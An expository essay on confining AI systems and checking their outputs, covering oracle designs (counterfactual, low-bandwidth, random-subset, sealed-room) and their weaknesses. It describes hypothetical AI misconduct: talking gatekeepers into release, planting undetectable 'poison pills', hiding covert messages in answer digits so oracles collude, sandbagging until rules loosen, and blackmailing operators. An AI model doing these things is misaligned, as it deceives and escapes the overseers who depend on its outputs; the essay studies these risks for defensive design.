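# Using the Output of a Confined AI: What People Can Verify and Act On

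## Why a safely confined AI may be of little use

A confined AI system is one that its operators have cut off from the outside world except for an output channel. The operators choose this channel and limit the form, size or timing of what passes through it. An oracle is a confined system that acts only by answering questions. For more than twenty years, writers on AI safety have considered confinement as a way to use a very capable system without having to trust its aims. Confinement addresses the danger of the system acting on the world directly, but its answers can still be dangerous. An answer is useful only if somebody acts on it, and that person may then do what the system could not do from confinement.

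In a discussion under Luke Muehlhauser's *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked what would change if an oracle automatically gave a detailed rationale for everything it said. Another replied with a thought experiment in which people ask the oracle to design a synthetic microbe that makes healthy bacon, and it returns the genome and a document explaining how the microbe works and how well it makes bacon. If the oracle was not acting in its users' interests, they might wonder what else the microbe would do once they had created it. The oracle could also list every design it had considered, with good reasons for rejecting each, but the list would be far too long for people to check. The first reader then suggested that a separate auditing program, outside the oracle's control, could read the oracle's logs and answer questions about them. The second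 replied that reasoning designed to leave innocent-looking logs might fool a simple auditor, and that an auditor clever enough to detect this might side with the oracle. The second reader said they were not confident in these objections, and the thread did not settle them.

### From leaking programs to oracles

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program may fail to work as advertised, or it may leak the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to the first problem short of certifying the program, but he thought it more bearable than a leak because the customer can use the incorrect outputs as evidence to claim restitution. A leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson therefore set the first problem aside and worked on preventing leaks.

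Lampson's list of possible leaks shows how hard it is to close every route. A program can write to a file that its owner reads later. It can also hide information in the bill, which the owner must see. A strict format for bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more work. A program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program monitors the machine's performance. With a suitable code, a message will get through however faint the effect, though perhaps very slowly. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all these leaks, but Lampson dismissed that rule as "quite impractical". His own solution was to let the customer dictate what went into each channel. Where that was too burdensome, he proposed limiting how much information a hidden channel could carry.

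Lampson's customer wanted the output and feared only what went elsewhere. Lampson could therefore leave harm from bad output to a claim for restitution, but that harm is the central concern with an oracle, whose users have to fear the output they asked for. People harmed by a bad microbe would also have evidence for a claim, but only after its release, and restitution would be of little use to them.

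*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the fullest early treatment of oracles, machines that do nothing but answer questions. It reviews a series of control methods and finds considerable difficulties even with a machine this limited. A companion paper, Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), describes an oracle without manipulators that people reach only by text, perhaps inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals or in a concrete bunker. Armstrong thought developers already had a good idea of how to confine an oracle physically, but he worried about the text. An oracle might talk its keepers into releasing it, make itself so important to the economy that nobody dared turn it off, or hand over brilliant technology containing "poison pills" that nobody could detect, such as the microbe.

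Armstrong gave two main reasons for confining an AI. Confinement rules out physical escape, which is a gain even if the AI can still persuade people. And people with violently opposed values could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, whereas they would never agree on what a safe autonomous AI should pursue. The second reason seems to support confining the AI more than it supports acting on its answers. Libertarians and communists may well agree that a microbe's genome should be accurate, but that agreement doesn't settle whether they should grow it.

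The philosopher David Chalmers made the general point in 2010. He imagined developers running an AI inside a simulated world from which no information could leak, and concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement was "impossible, or at least pointless". To be useful or even interesting to people, a system must affect them, and even observing it lets information out. "Pointless" therefore follows from what it means to use something, and it applies to weak systems as well as strong ones. The claim that no box would hold a superintelligence has less support, because it depends on a forecast of how persuasive such a system would be. There is little direct evidence for that forecast. In role-plays that Armstrong recounts, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and talked three of five human gatekeepers into letting him out. Chalmers still thought that imperfect confinement would probably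 give people an initial period in which to observe early systems without handing them control, and that this was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

A tightly restricted AI may be safe but of limited use. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, mentions a machine that would tell people only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. *Oracle* says that people might be able to build such a machine safely, but identifies no way to use it to save the world. That is a high bar, and the machine would still be useful to mathematicians. But people who receive only a "yes" must take it on trust, unless a checker inside the confinement has read the proof and passes out only its verdict. Letting out the proof itself would carry more risk, but would allow people to check the answer.

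### Correct, safe to act on, understood

People who receive an output may want to know whether it is correct, whether it is safe to act on, and whether they understand it. The microbe shows why a good answer to one of these questions should not raise confidence in the others, though it often does. The genome is correct if the organism built from it makes healthy bacon. It is safe to act on if the organism does nothing harmful in the factory or in the river outside. Biologists understand it if they can follow how the genes produce the result and would notice a part that did not belong. An oracle could produce a genome that is correct but unsafe to act on. The explanatory document might not give biologists the understanding they need, even if it is clear, because it may describe how the microbe makes bacon and leave out whatever else it does.

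The first question is easiest to settle when people can write a specification, an exact statement of what an output must satisfy. "Makes healthy bacon" is too vague to be a good one. More exact requirements, such as a protein content or growth rate, still leave a specification gap between what the test covers and what people wanted to know, and the test can miss the harmful side effect as a result. Understanding the output might close some of that gap, so its legibility matters too. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker program can follow an output and find its errors.

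Another commenter in the thread under Muehlhauser's post thought that existing safety procedures already cover the second question. Governments require tests of new drugs, and a supposed cancer cure that killed every living cell would fail them. The commenter thought an oracle without goals of its own was about as likely as a well-meaning but imperfect human designer to produce a disaster that passes every test, but conceded that a system with hostile aims would be worse, since it could try to pass the tests. How far people can rely on such tests therefore depends a good deal on whether the system is hostile, because regulators built drug trials to catch mistakes and have had less practice with a designer who studies the trial and works around it.

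### When checking costs less than producing

An untrusted oracle saves its users work only when checking an answer takes less work than finding it. For some tasks checking takes vastly less, and the standard example is factoring. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two secret primes from their product, a large number that is made public. Anyone given a proposed pair of primes can multiply them and see at once whether they are right.

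On September 19, 2026, the engineer Stephen Weis factored one of the scheme's old challenge numbers, RSA-896, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the 270-digit number and its two factors of 135 digits each. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years, the equivalent of roughly 1,100 processors running continuously. Checking the result takes one multiplication, which requires some 18,000 products of single digits by the method taught in school and well under a second on a laptop. A reader can begin by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. Agreement in three digits is weak evidence, but the full multiplication proves that the two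 factors produce RSA-896, and a quick standard test confirms that both are prime.

Neither step requires any opinion about Weis or Claude, and a slightly earlier case shows this more clearly. At the start of September, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a string of 130 digits that he said divided another challenge number, RSA-260. Hall reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu said almost nothing about his method beyond a remark, perhaps a joke, about paper and pencil. The previous record had taken several months on thousands of computers, and a member of the team behind it estimated that factoring RSA-260 would cost about three times as much. Anyone could check Lu's answer by division, and it was correct, although nobody outside knew how he had found it.

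An answer that is easy to check can still be dangerous. The factors of a retired challenge number would harm no one, but the factors of a key that a bank still uses would let whoever held them read secret messages. People can confirm either answer by multiplying the factors, but that doesn't show whether anyone should have asked for it or who should see it.

No one has proved that factoring must be hard. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes how AI agents working with cryptographers lowered the cost of attacking older, shorter keys, while keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. In late November rumours spread that an AI company was holding back a much faster method. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) found no evidence for them and noted that the RSA-896 result came from assembling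 computing power, not from a new algorithm. A faster method would narrow the gap between producing and checking an answer by making the factors easier to find, while checking them would stay as easy as it is now.

Factoring is an extreme case and doesn't represent everything an AI might hand over. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how the effort of checking an answer compares with the effort of producing it. A finished sudoku is trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to verify as to do. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a proposed diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds to state and years to test on a population. The microbe, like the diet, would surely take much longer to test than to propose.

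Checking that a website works is easier than checking that it is safe. Wei treats the software behind a site like Instagram as easy to verify because any layperson can quickly see whether the site works, even though a team needs years to write it. But a layperson can't see whether the site stores passwords safely or passes private pictures to a stranger, and these questions matter most when the software comes from an untrusted system.

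People can sometimes make output easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei gives the examples of answer keys for mathematics competitions and tests for programming exercises, which can save people from reading the code line by line. Preparing these aids takes effort, and the tests cover only what their writers thought of. Wei also expects AI to become strongest on tasks with quick, objective checks, because developers can train systems against those checks. If he is right, a confined system will tend to be most capable where its users need to trust it least. That would help people who want the factors of a number or a formal proof more than people who want advice on policy or a new organism.

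### The value of acting on an output

A simple model shows how these considerations pull against each other. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real oracle. A producer, the system that makes outputs, delivers one. A checker, a person or program, accepts or rejects it, and people act on it only if the checker accepts. The expected value of the whole procedure is

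(1 − p)(1 − f)V − p(1 − d)L − c

where p is the chance that the output is harmful, d the share of harmful outputs that the checker catches, f the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects, V the gain from acting on a good output, L the loss from acting on a harmful one, and c the cost of checking. The first term is the gain from good outputs that get through. The second is the loss from false acceptances, harmful outputs that pass the check. A poison pill counts as harmful even when it also does what people asked, and a rejected output brings neither gain nor loss.

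Take p = 1%, V = 1 and L = 1,000, and suppose that the check is free and never rejects anything good. Without any check, acting has an expected value of 0.99 − 10, a heavy loss, although 99 outputs in 100 are fine. To break even, the checker must let through less than 0.099 of the harmful outputs, so it must catch more than about 90% of them. The requirement moves quickly as the numbers change:

| Chance of harm (p) | Loss (L) | Good outputs rejected (f) | Cost of checking (c) | Harmful outputs the check must catch (d) |
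|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 0 | more than 1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | more than 90% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | more than 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | more than 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50% | 0.2 | more than 97% |

Almost any check is good enough when the possible loss is only a hundred times the gain, but at ten thousand times the gain, a checker that misses one harmful output in fifty is inadequate. The last row shows a strict checker that discards half the good outputs and uses up a fifth of the gain. If c exceeds the gain left after the check discards some good outputs, acting is not worthwhile even if the checker catches every harmful one. Adding 900-digit numbers comes close to this, since a user who has to redo the sum to check it might as well have done it alone. This verification burden (the time, skill and computing needed for a check) limits what a confined system can contribute,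 even if it never tries to cause harm.

Confinement affects several of these variables at once. An oracle that may only say yes or no probably has a small L and, for most purposes, a small V. A genome has a large V, a large L and, unless biologists can read it very well, a poor d. Allowing the AI to output more is worthwhile only if checking also improves.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of p. Armstrong proposed estimating it by sampling: ask the oracle only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then pick perhaps a thousand of its answers at random and test them exhaustively. People must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot tell which answers they will test. This is sensible, but the model shows that it helps little when the stakes are high. If all thousand answers prove harmless, people can conclude with the usual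 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of answers are harmful. With V = 1 and L = 1,000, acting without further checks is worthwhile only if that share is below about 0.1%, which would take some 3,000 harmless answers to establish. The sample also provides no direct evidence about questions people cannot solve themselves, which are the ones they would most want an oracle to answer.

The estimate of d, the share of flaws caught, is no more reliable. Testers can plant flaws in outputs and count how many the checkers find, but this only measures how well checkers catch the flaws that testers thought to plant. The result may be a fair guide for a producer that makes honest mistakes. But d could be far lower for a producer that models its checkers and looks for what they miss, and the formula doesn't account for this because it treats d as a fixed number.

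Most of the evidence on how people check AI output comes from unconfined systems. Two of the cases ahead are proposals for confined ones. The first is for oracles that give only a few bits, or answers that nobody reads, and the second is for a container with a proof that it will hold no matter what the model inside it emits. The other cases involve ordinary AI systems. In one, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and computers have checked the proof. Others cover OpenAI's mathematics papers, AI-written software, an AI that prescribes medication, a drug designed with AI, and models trained to give checkable answers. These cases bear on confinement because their checks do not rely on trusting the producer, and users of a confined system would need such checks. AI-written safety research has no mechanical test, and researchers dispute whether checking it is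 any easier than doing it.

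## Oracles limited to a few bits or to answers nobody reads

If an oracle can harm people only through its answers, its designers can try to make a harmful answer unrewarding or make it impossible to give. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed one design of each kind. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would lead its readers to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will then choose that output, whatever the question.

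### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Operators could switch the oracle off for good before anyone reads its answer. It would then gain nothing by manipulating its readers, but it would gain nothing by answering well either. Armstrong and O'Rourke keep the shutdown and add a rare exception. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a counterfactual oracle, because it answers as if nobody would ever see the answer. Its reward is

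R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F the quantity that the oracle had to predict, S a score for accuracy, and I equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The score has to be one that the oracle maximises, on average, by reporting its honest expectation of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², has this property. Its average is minus the variance of F, minus the squared distance between the answer and the mean of F. In an erasure the answer cannot affect F, so the oracle can do nothing about the variance and does best by reporting the mean.

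Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time, an honest forecast would score 0.9, and a message crafted to win the oracle's release would score 0.2. The honest forecast then has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the crafted message 0.002. In the other 99% of cases, both receive zero reward, even if the message wins the oracle's release, because the episode ends before anyone reads the answer. Changing the erasure rate would scale both figures equally, so the honest forecast has the higher expected reward at any rate above zero.

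The argument assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring, and that training has produced a system that pursues only the reward for this one question. Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI safety forums, questioned the second assumption in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. He saw the design as a familiar kind of machine learning in which a random draw decides, after the system has answered, whether that answer becomes a training example. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described much the same scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The scheme is attractive because a system that cannot predict the draw has to treat every answer as one that may be used for training. But Wei Dai thought it wrong or misleading to call the oracle safe for this reason. Training might produce a system with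 some other aim that happens to score well. A hostile party might also seize control of the scoring during an erasure, and the oracle would then gain by giving whatever answer suited that party.

### Forecasts about a world without the forecast

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so its prediction can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people did see it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, as though investors and customers had reacted to the news. The network learned only from cases in which its prediction was erased before anyone read it, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the others. If a company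 would have made 6, the trained network predicts 6, but the company makes 7.8 after people read the prediction. Across all 26 companies, perfect counterfactual forecasts would have a root-mean-square error of about 4.4 when people read them, compared with an average profit of 12.5 when nobody does.

For the published figure to come true, a forecaster would have to announce 10.5 for that company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) prefers such self-consistent answers because anyone who asks a question already knows that they will read the reply. But a question often has more than one self-consistent answer. If depositors believe what an oracle predicts about their bank, "it will survive" and "it will fail" may each come true, so an oracle that picks one decides what happens to the bank. The paper therefore proposes an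 oracle that reports a set of answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) leaves the choice to a separate part of the system, which applies explicit criteria that people can audit. The counterfactual oracle does not have to choose between such answers, but its forecasts are unreliable wherever publishing them would change the outcome.

Users could also ask an ordinary predictor to suppose that its answer will have no influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers this but notes that any probability may look valid if the supposition contradicts the system's training data. Actually erasing answers deprives users of them, but it supplies cases in which the supposition was true.

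The scoring rules out many useful questions, because a machine must be able to mark each answer later against a source chosen in advance. People can ask what a share price will be in three months. They can ask whether a treatment will work only if doctors test it after an erasure and supply the result. They can't ask for the genome of the bacon microbe, because somebody would have to grow the organism to score the answer, and the answer nobody was meant to read would then be a living organism in a laboratory. A simulation could replace the laboratory, but the oracle would then be designing a microbe to do well in the simulation. The same difficulty excludes most other designs, from drugs to machines.

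A partial way round this is to ask the oracle what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. In 2019 Armstrong announced a *Contest* with $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be both safe and useful to put to these oracles, and according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best entries for this design all took that approach. Wei Dai, for example, suggested asking a counterfactual oracle which posts would rank highest on an AI safety forum over some future period if nobody saw its answer. In an erasure, a program would compare the prediction with the posts that people actually wrote. The oracle can also produce a design this way, by forecasting the one people would come up with. The result will be about as good as people would have managed, but it will arrive sooner. People must still do the work whenever an erasure comes up, which at a 1% rate means about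 one job in a hundred. If the program that compares the texts is a machine-learning model, an answer might exploit its flaws, and Wei Dai suggested falling back on a cruder measure of similarity in that case.

### Choosing from a short list

In the second design, people do read the answer and act on it, and the oracle's reward depends on what follows. To limit the danger, they fix a list of allowable answers before they ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a low-bandwidth oracle. A choice between yes and no carries one bit of information, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible answers, so five bits allow 32 answers and ten allow 1,024. One way to draw up the list is to estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones, but nobody has a good method for making that estimate.

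The number of bits limits how much the oracle can convey, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke require that no answer on the list could lead to the oracle's escape. People who intend to use the answers must also be willing to carry out their planned response to every answer on the list, even if the oracle chose it for the worst possible reason. If one answer among 1,024 is disastrous, a hostile oracle will choose it every time, whereas an oracle choosing at random would pick it about 0.1% of the time.

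This means that people have to verify the possible answers before they ask the question. Biologists could list 1,024 microbes that they had designed themselves and ask which would make the best bacon. To be safe, they would have to check beforehand that all 1,024 were harmless, even though they would use only one. The oracle could save them only the work of comparing the microbes for taste and yield, and it could never offer them a microbe they had not thought of.

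Other lists need hardly any checking. One entry in the *Contest* proposed asking an oracle for the most serious bug in a piece of software. Each possible answer pairs a place in the code with a type of fault. Experts search that place for that fault and reward the oracle according to how serious it is. For a million lines of code and 16 types of fault, the answer carries about 24 bits. None of the 16 million possible answers does much harm, since a wrong one only wastes the experts' time. A right one is far easier to confirm than it was to find. The oracle could still name a minor bug instead of a worse one, but it would lose reward, and the experts would be no worse off than if they had never asked.

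People can also use this design when they have no objective measure of success. A funder could ask which of a million research projects to support, which takes an answer of about 20 bits. The funder also supports a project picked at random for comparison, and after a year rewards the oracle if its choice has done better, a judgment that can be entirely subjective. Another prize-winning idea was to have the oracle pick the criticism most worth thinking about from a list of possible criticisms of a plan. In both cases the oracle helps people direct effort that they would have to make anyway.

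Since people see the answer before the reward is settled, a low-bandwidth oracle can earn more reward by making its prediction come true. If asked which share will rise most in the coming week, it might name one that will rise because investors hear of the recommendation. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone learns it. The bug question meets this condition because telling people where a bug is doesn't create one. The research funder's question meets it only in part, since a project may do better because people hear that the oracle chose it.

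### How much harm a yes or no can do

People often object that an oracle limited to yes or no can still spell out anything, given enough questions. A user who wants a harmful program could ask whether its first bit is a 1, then whether its second bit is, and have a kilobyte of code after 8,192 answers. Here the harm comes from the user, and whoever runs the oracle could refuse such questions. It would be more troubling if the oracle behaved well until people trusted it and then shaped its answers so that, together, they led people to carry out its plan. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the oracle be rewarded for one answer at a time, with no stake in what happens after many questions, so that it gains nothing by starting a long plan. Wei Dai's doubt about what training produces applies here too, because an oracle with longer-term aims could give the same answers as a short-sighted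 one until it had won people's trust.

A single bit can also do harm, if enough depends on it. One entry in the *Contest* had the oracle choose the best course of action from a list written by people, who would later judge the consequences. Another participant in the discussion described how this might go wrong. Suppose a hostile AI is about to appear and one of the listed actions would stop it. If nothing stops it, it will take over the scoring and give the oracle full marks, so the oracle does best by recommending a different action. This could happen even if people had vetted every action on the list and found each one harmless, because the harm comes from not taking the action that would stop the hostile AI.

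People who vet a list of answers can be sure only that the outcome will be no worse than the worst answer on it would bring. That is reassuring when the oracle is choosing among projects that are all worth funding. But the list for a question such as "Is this microbe safe to release?" has to include the wrong answer, so a hostile oracle can mislead people with a single bit.

### Several oracles at once

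Both designs become weaker when more than one oracle is running. Suppose people are confident in any five-bit message but want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second for the rest. But they have vetted only the 32 five-bit messages, and the two oracles together can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 ten-bit ones. If people can reward the oracles only once they have both halves, each oracle may contribute half of a dangerous message that benefits both. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose splitting a question only where people can verify each part separately. People then check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second.

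For counterfactual oracles, the corresponding mistake is to respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts this, it will forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so the erasure won't remove the influence of oracles. A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that the same problem could arise without carelessness if several firms each run a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market. When one firm's answer is erased, traders still read the others, so each oracle learns from a market that the other oracles' answers have moved. If ten firms each erase 1% of their answers independently, the chance that all ten erase at once is 1 in 10²⁰. The firms would have to agree to erase at the same times, which competitors may be unwilling to do.

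A contest participant also found a stranger problem, for which Armstrong awarded $150. Suppose that an oracle makes a forecast two days ahead, and that a hostile AI will take control tomorrow. If an erasure occurs, that AI could give the oracle its full reward. It might do so only if the oracle's answer would, if people read it, bring the AI into existence sooner. An earlier oracle whose forecast period overlaps with this one could make the same bargain with the AI that now arrives early, and so on back in time. The participant accepted a fairly easy remedy: whenever an oracle that forecasts N days ahead has an erasure, everyone stops using oracles for N days. This prevents a chain of such bargains, though a single one remains possible.

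Armstrong later conceded in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that oracles would not need the future AI, because two counterfactual oracles are enough. Each uses the least significant digits of its answer to hide the design of an AI that would reward the other. They need no contact, as long as each can work out that the other will reason the same way. Armstrong added that whether oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions, their incentives and people's precautions. A commenter thought that running only one oracle might not help, because it could not be sure it was the only one.

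These bargains require oracles that can predict one another's choices and secretly design a powerful AI, so the case of the competing firms seems more pressing. Rounding would also help against the hidden designs, because a three-digit forecast carries about ten bits, which leaves little room for the design of an AI. But rounding also turns the counterfactual oracle into a low-bandwidth one, so its answers can no longer be as long as people like, which was its main advantage.

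### Demanding an answer from a random subset

Another proposal, debated on LessWrong, is meant to let people use long answers from a possibly hostile oracle. People first write a test for whether an output is satisfactory. A few satisfactory outputs may also be dangerous, because they serve some purpose of the oracle's own. People then randomly choose a hash function, a rule that in this case assigns every possible output a number from 0 to 999,999, and announce that they will accept only a satisfactory output whose number is 0. The oracle has to search within a random one-millionth of the possible outputs. A simple program can check the number without understanding the output.

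Suppose that a thousand of a billion satisfactory outputs are dangerous. On average, about 1,000 satisfactory outputs and 0.001 dangerous ones will have the number 0. The chance that any dangerous output remains is therefore at most one in a thousand, and if none remains, the oracle can't find one, however intelligent it is. The chance that people have accidentally ruled out every satisfactory output is also below one in a thousand. These odds are good for a single question, but over a thousand questions people should expect about one dangerous output to remain, and a hostile oracle would be looking for it.

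The result depends on how rare the dangerous outputs are among the satisfactory ones:

| Dangerous outputs per billion satisfactory ones | Share of outputs that people allow | Satisfactory outputs left | Dangerous outputs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 100 |

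A stricter draw removes satisfactory and dangerous outputs in the same proportion, so it cannot improve a poor ratio between them. To keep about 1,000 satisfactory outputs with only a one-in-a-thousand risk of keeping a dangerous one, people need at least a million satisfactory outputs for every dangerous one.

The argument for such a ratio is that a plan for taking over the world is extremely hard to devise, so very few of the outputs that solve an ordinary problem will also contain one. This seems right for harm that requires adding something elaborate to the output. A ratio of a million to one corresponds to only 20 bits, or two and a half characters of text. A hidden routine in a program might be hundreds of characters long, and most of them would have to be exactly right, while a harmless program could have almost anything in their place. Programs with that routine would therefore be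 far rarer than one in a million.

An oracle's answer can also cause harm by leaving something out. One critic imagined asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer and getting one that involved running a lot of software on rented computers. The plan is sound and hides nothing, but it never mentions setting a password on the databases. Within hours, outsiders find the files and copy the oracle. Insecure plans may well be as common as secure ones, because security takes deliberate effort. The critic added that a hostile oracle could exploit this with a single choice between two respectable brands of database, one of which is open to anyone by default.

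The proposal's author replied that such leaks are ordinary accidents, which people can prevent by ordinary means, and that having only accidents to worry about would be a great gain. The gain is real if the draw leaves the oracle with no dangerous output to choose. But if many plans have a flaw that could cause an accident, many of those plans will remain after the draw, and the oracle can choose one on purpose. If one satisfactory plan in ten has such a flaw, about 100 of the 1,000 remaining plans will have one, as in the last row of the table. An indifferent oracle would deliver a flawed plan a tenth of the time, and a hostile one would do so every time. Another reader thought that dangerous outputs would not be rare for the most ambitious tasks, since most solutions would involve technology powerful enough to take over the world.

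Nobody knows how many satisfactory outputs exist, so people have to guess how strict to make the draw. If the oracle reports finding nothing, they will want to relax the rule, and a deceptive oracle could keep reporting failure until they relax it enough to let something dangerous through. The author suggested comparing several oracles and discarding any that people catch holding back, but conceded that this would fail if all sufficiently capable oracles adopted the same strategy. The rule also makes the oracle's work harder. If its best method is to generate satisfactory outputs and look up their numbers, it will have to produce about a million for each one people accept.

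The method works best for formal proofs and small programs, because people can write an exact test for them. It does nothing about the specification gap, because harmful side effects that the test doesn't cover may not be rare among the outputs that pass.

### A sealed room with the operator inside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, confine the person who reads the AI's output along with the AI. Their system is called Boxed Myopic AI, and it is "myopic" because it pursues reward only within the current episode. A human operator sits in a sealed room with a screen. The AI and the operator exchange text messages of limited length, and the operator gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and every remaining step automatically gets a reward of 0 before the door opens.

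An AI that maximises reward would normally have a reason to seek power, since with enough power it could set its own reward and stop anyone from interfering. In the sealed room it has no such reason. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who must leave the room to act on it, and by then every reward the AI is pursuing has been settled. The AI may have good reason to influence the operator's actions, but only those inside the room.

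This works only if the room is very well sealed. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer erases its memory and explosives destroy the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues rate this risk to the operator as far smaller than a coal miner's, and they think a nation or a large company could afford the installation.

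The mathematical difficulty is that the AI has to learn how its situation works from experience that fits more than one explanation. One explanation is that its reward is the number the operator enters. Another is that its reward is the number stored in a certain part of the computer's memory. The two numbers match as long as nobody tampers with the memory. An AI that acted on the second explanation might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change the stored number.

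Cohen and colleagues respond by giving a higher starting probability to models of the world that need less memory. Each model's starting probability is multiplied by a factor β for every unit of memory it needs to predict what happens during an episode. Ten extra units reduce that probability by a factor of about a thousand if β is one half, and ten billion if β is one tenth. A model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and update it between episodes, when memory use isn't counted. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

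They call a model benign if the rewards in an episode do not depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode caused. Their main safety theorem states that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the AI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards. A companion theorem states that the AI's rewards will in the long run be at least as high as those of a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often. Both theorems assume that the true model of the world is among those the AI considers. The safety theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

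Including the true model makes the system impossible to build as it stands, since it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still calls the system impractical and offers it as a guide for practical designs. The assumption about memory has only slight support. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that had done well on ten standard test environments and found that those for larger environments generally used larger neural networks, from around 20 units in the smallest environments to 1,600 in one of the largest. This suggests that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but it is little evidence that the particular models that would make an AI dangerous are always larger than the true one. The researchers present it only as a sign that the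 assumption can be tested.

Also, the theorem guarantees only that the AI will be unambitious from some unspecified episode onwards, and nobody running the system could tell whether that episode had come. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI would learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

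### What the operator carries out

The design doesn't limit what the operator may remember, repeat or build after leaving. The theorem is about the AI's reasons for acting and doesn't show that its advice is good. The operator rewards answers before anyone can try them outside, so the AI does best by giving an answer that convinces the operator. That answer will be correct only so far as the operator can recognise a correct one.

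In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum discussion of an early version of the paper, Wei Dai gave an example in which this leads to a wrong answer. The operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, the AI gets more reward by replying no, because an operator who hears yes will leave the room and the remaining rewards will be zero. Cohen accepted the point and narrowed the claim to say that the system can do any task the operator can reward without leaving. That includes giving an answer that sounds plausible to the operator, but not giving the true answer to a hard question. Tasks that a program can check also qualify, and they don't require an operator in the room.

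In the same discussion, Christiano raised the practical objection that people who relied on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind others whose AI advisers worked under fewer restrictions. Cohen replied that once the danger of a power-seeking AI has gone, people are free to experiment. If a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, a team can start another episode with a better understanding of the problem and ask for the best argument against a new proposal. Cohen also described a variant in which the operator reads the AI's answer and then, before leaving, makes a prediction about a randomly chosen question. People later check the prediction against events outside, and its accuracy determines the AI's reward. This would give the AI a reason to teach the operator something true, though Cohen did not claim much confidence that it would work.

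Cohen and colleagues took more seriously a further objection, that the AI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it received a high reward. They answered that the AI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent this by doing nothing after leaving the room. That defence is sound if the operator recognises the threat, but an operator who does nothing also makes no use of the session. People who want a new drug or microbe from the system will have to act on what it tells them. The AI has no reason to make the microbe harmful, but it has reason to make it safe only in ways the operator would notice. Cohen's plan to learn from faulty answers works well for a flawed proof, which people can correct in the next episode, but they would need to find a fault in a microbe before releasing it.

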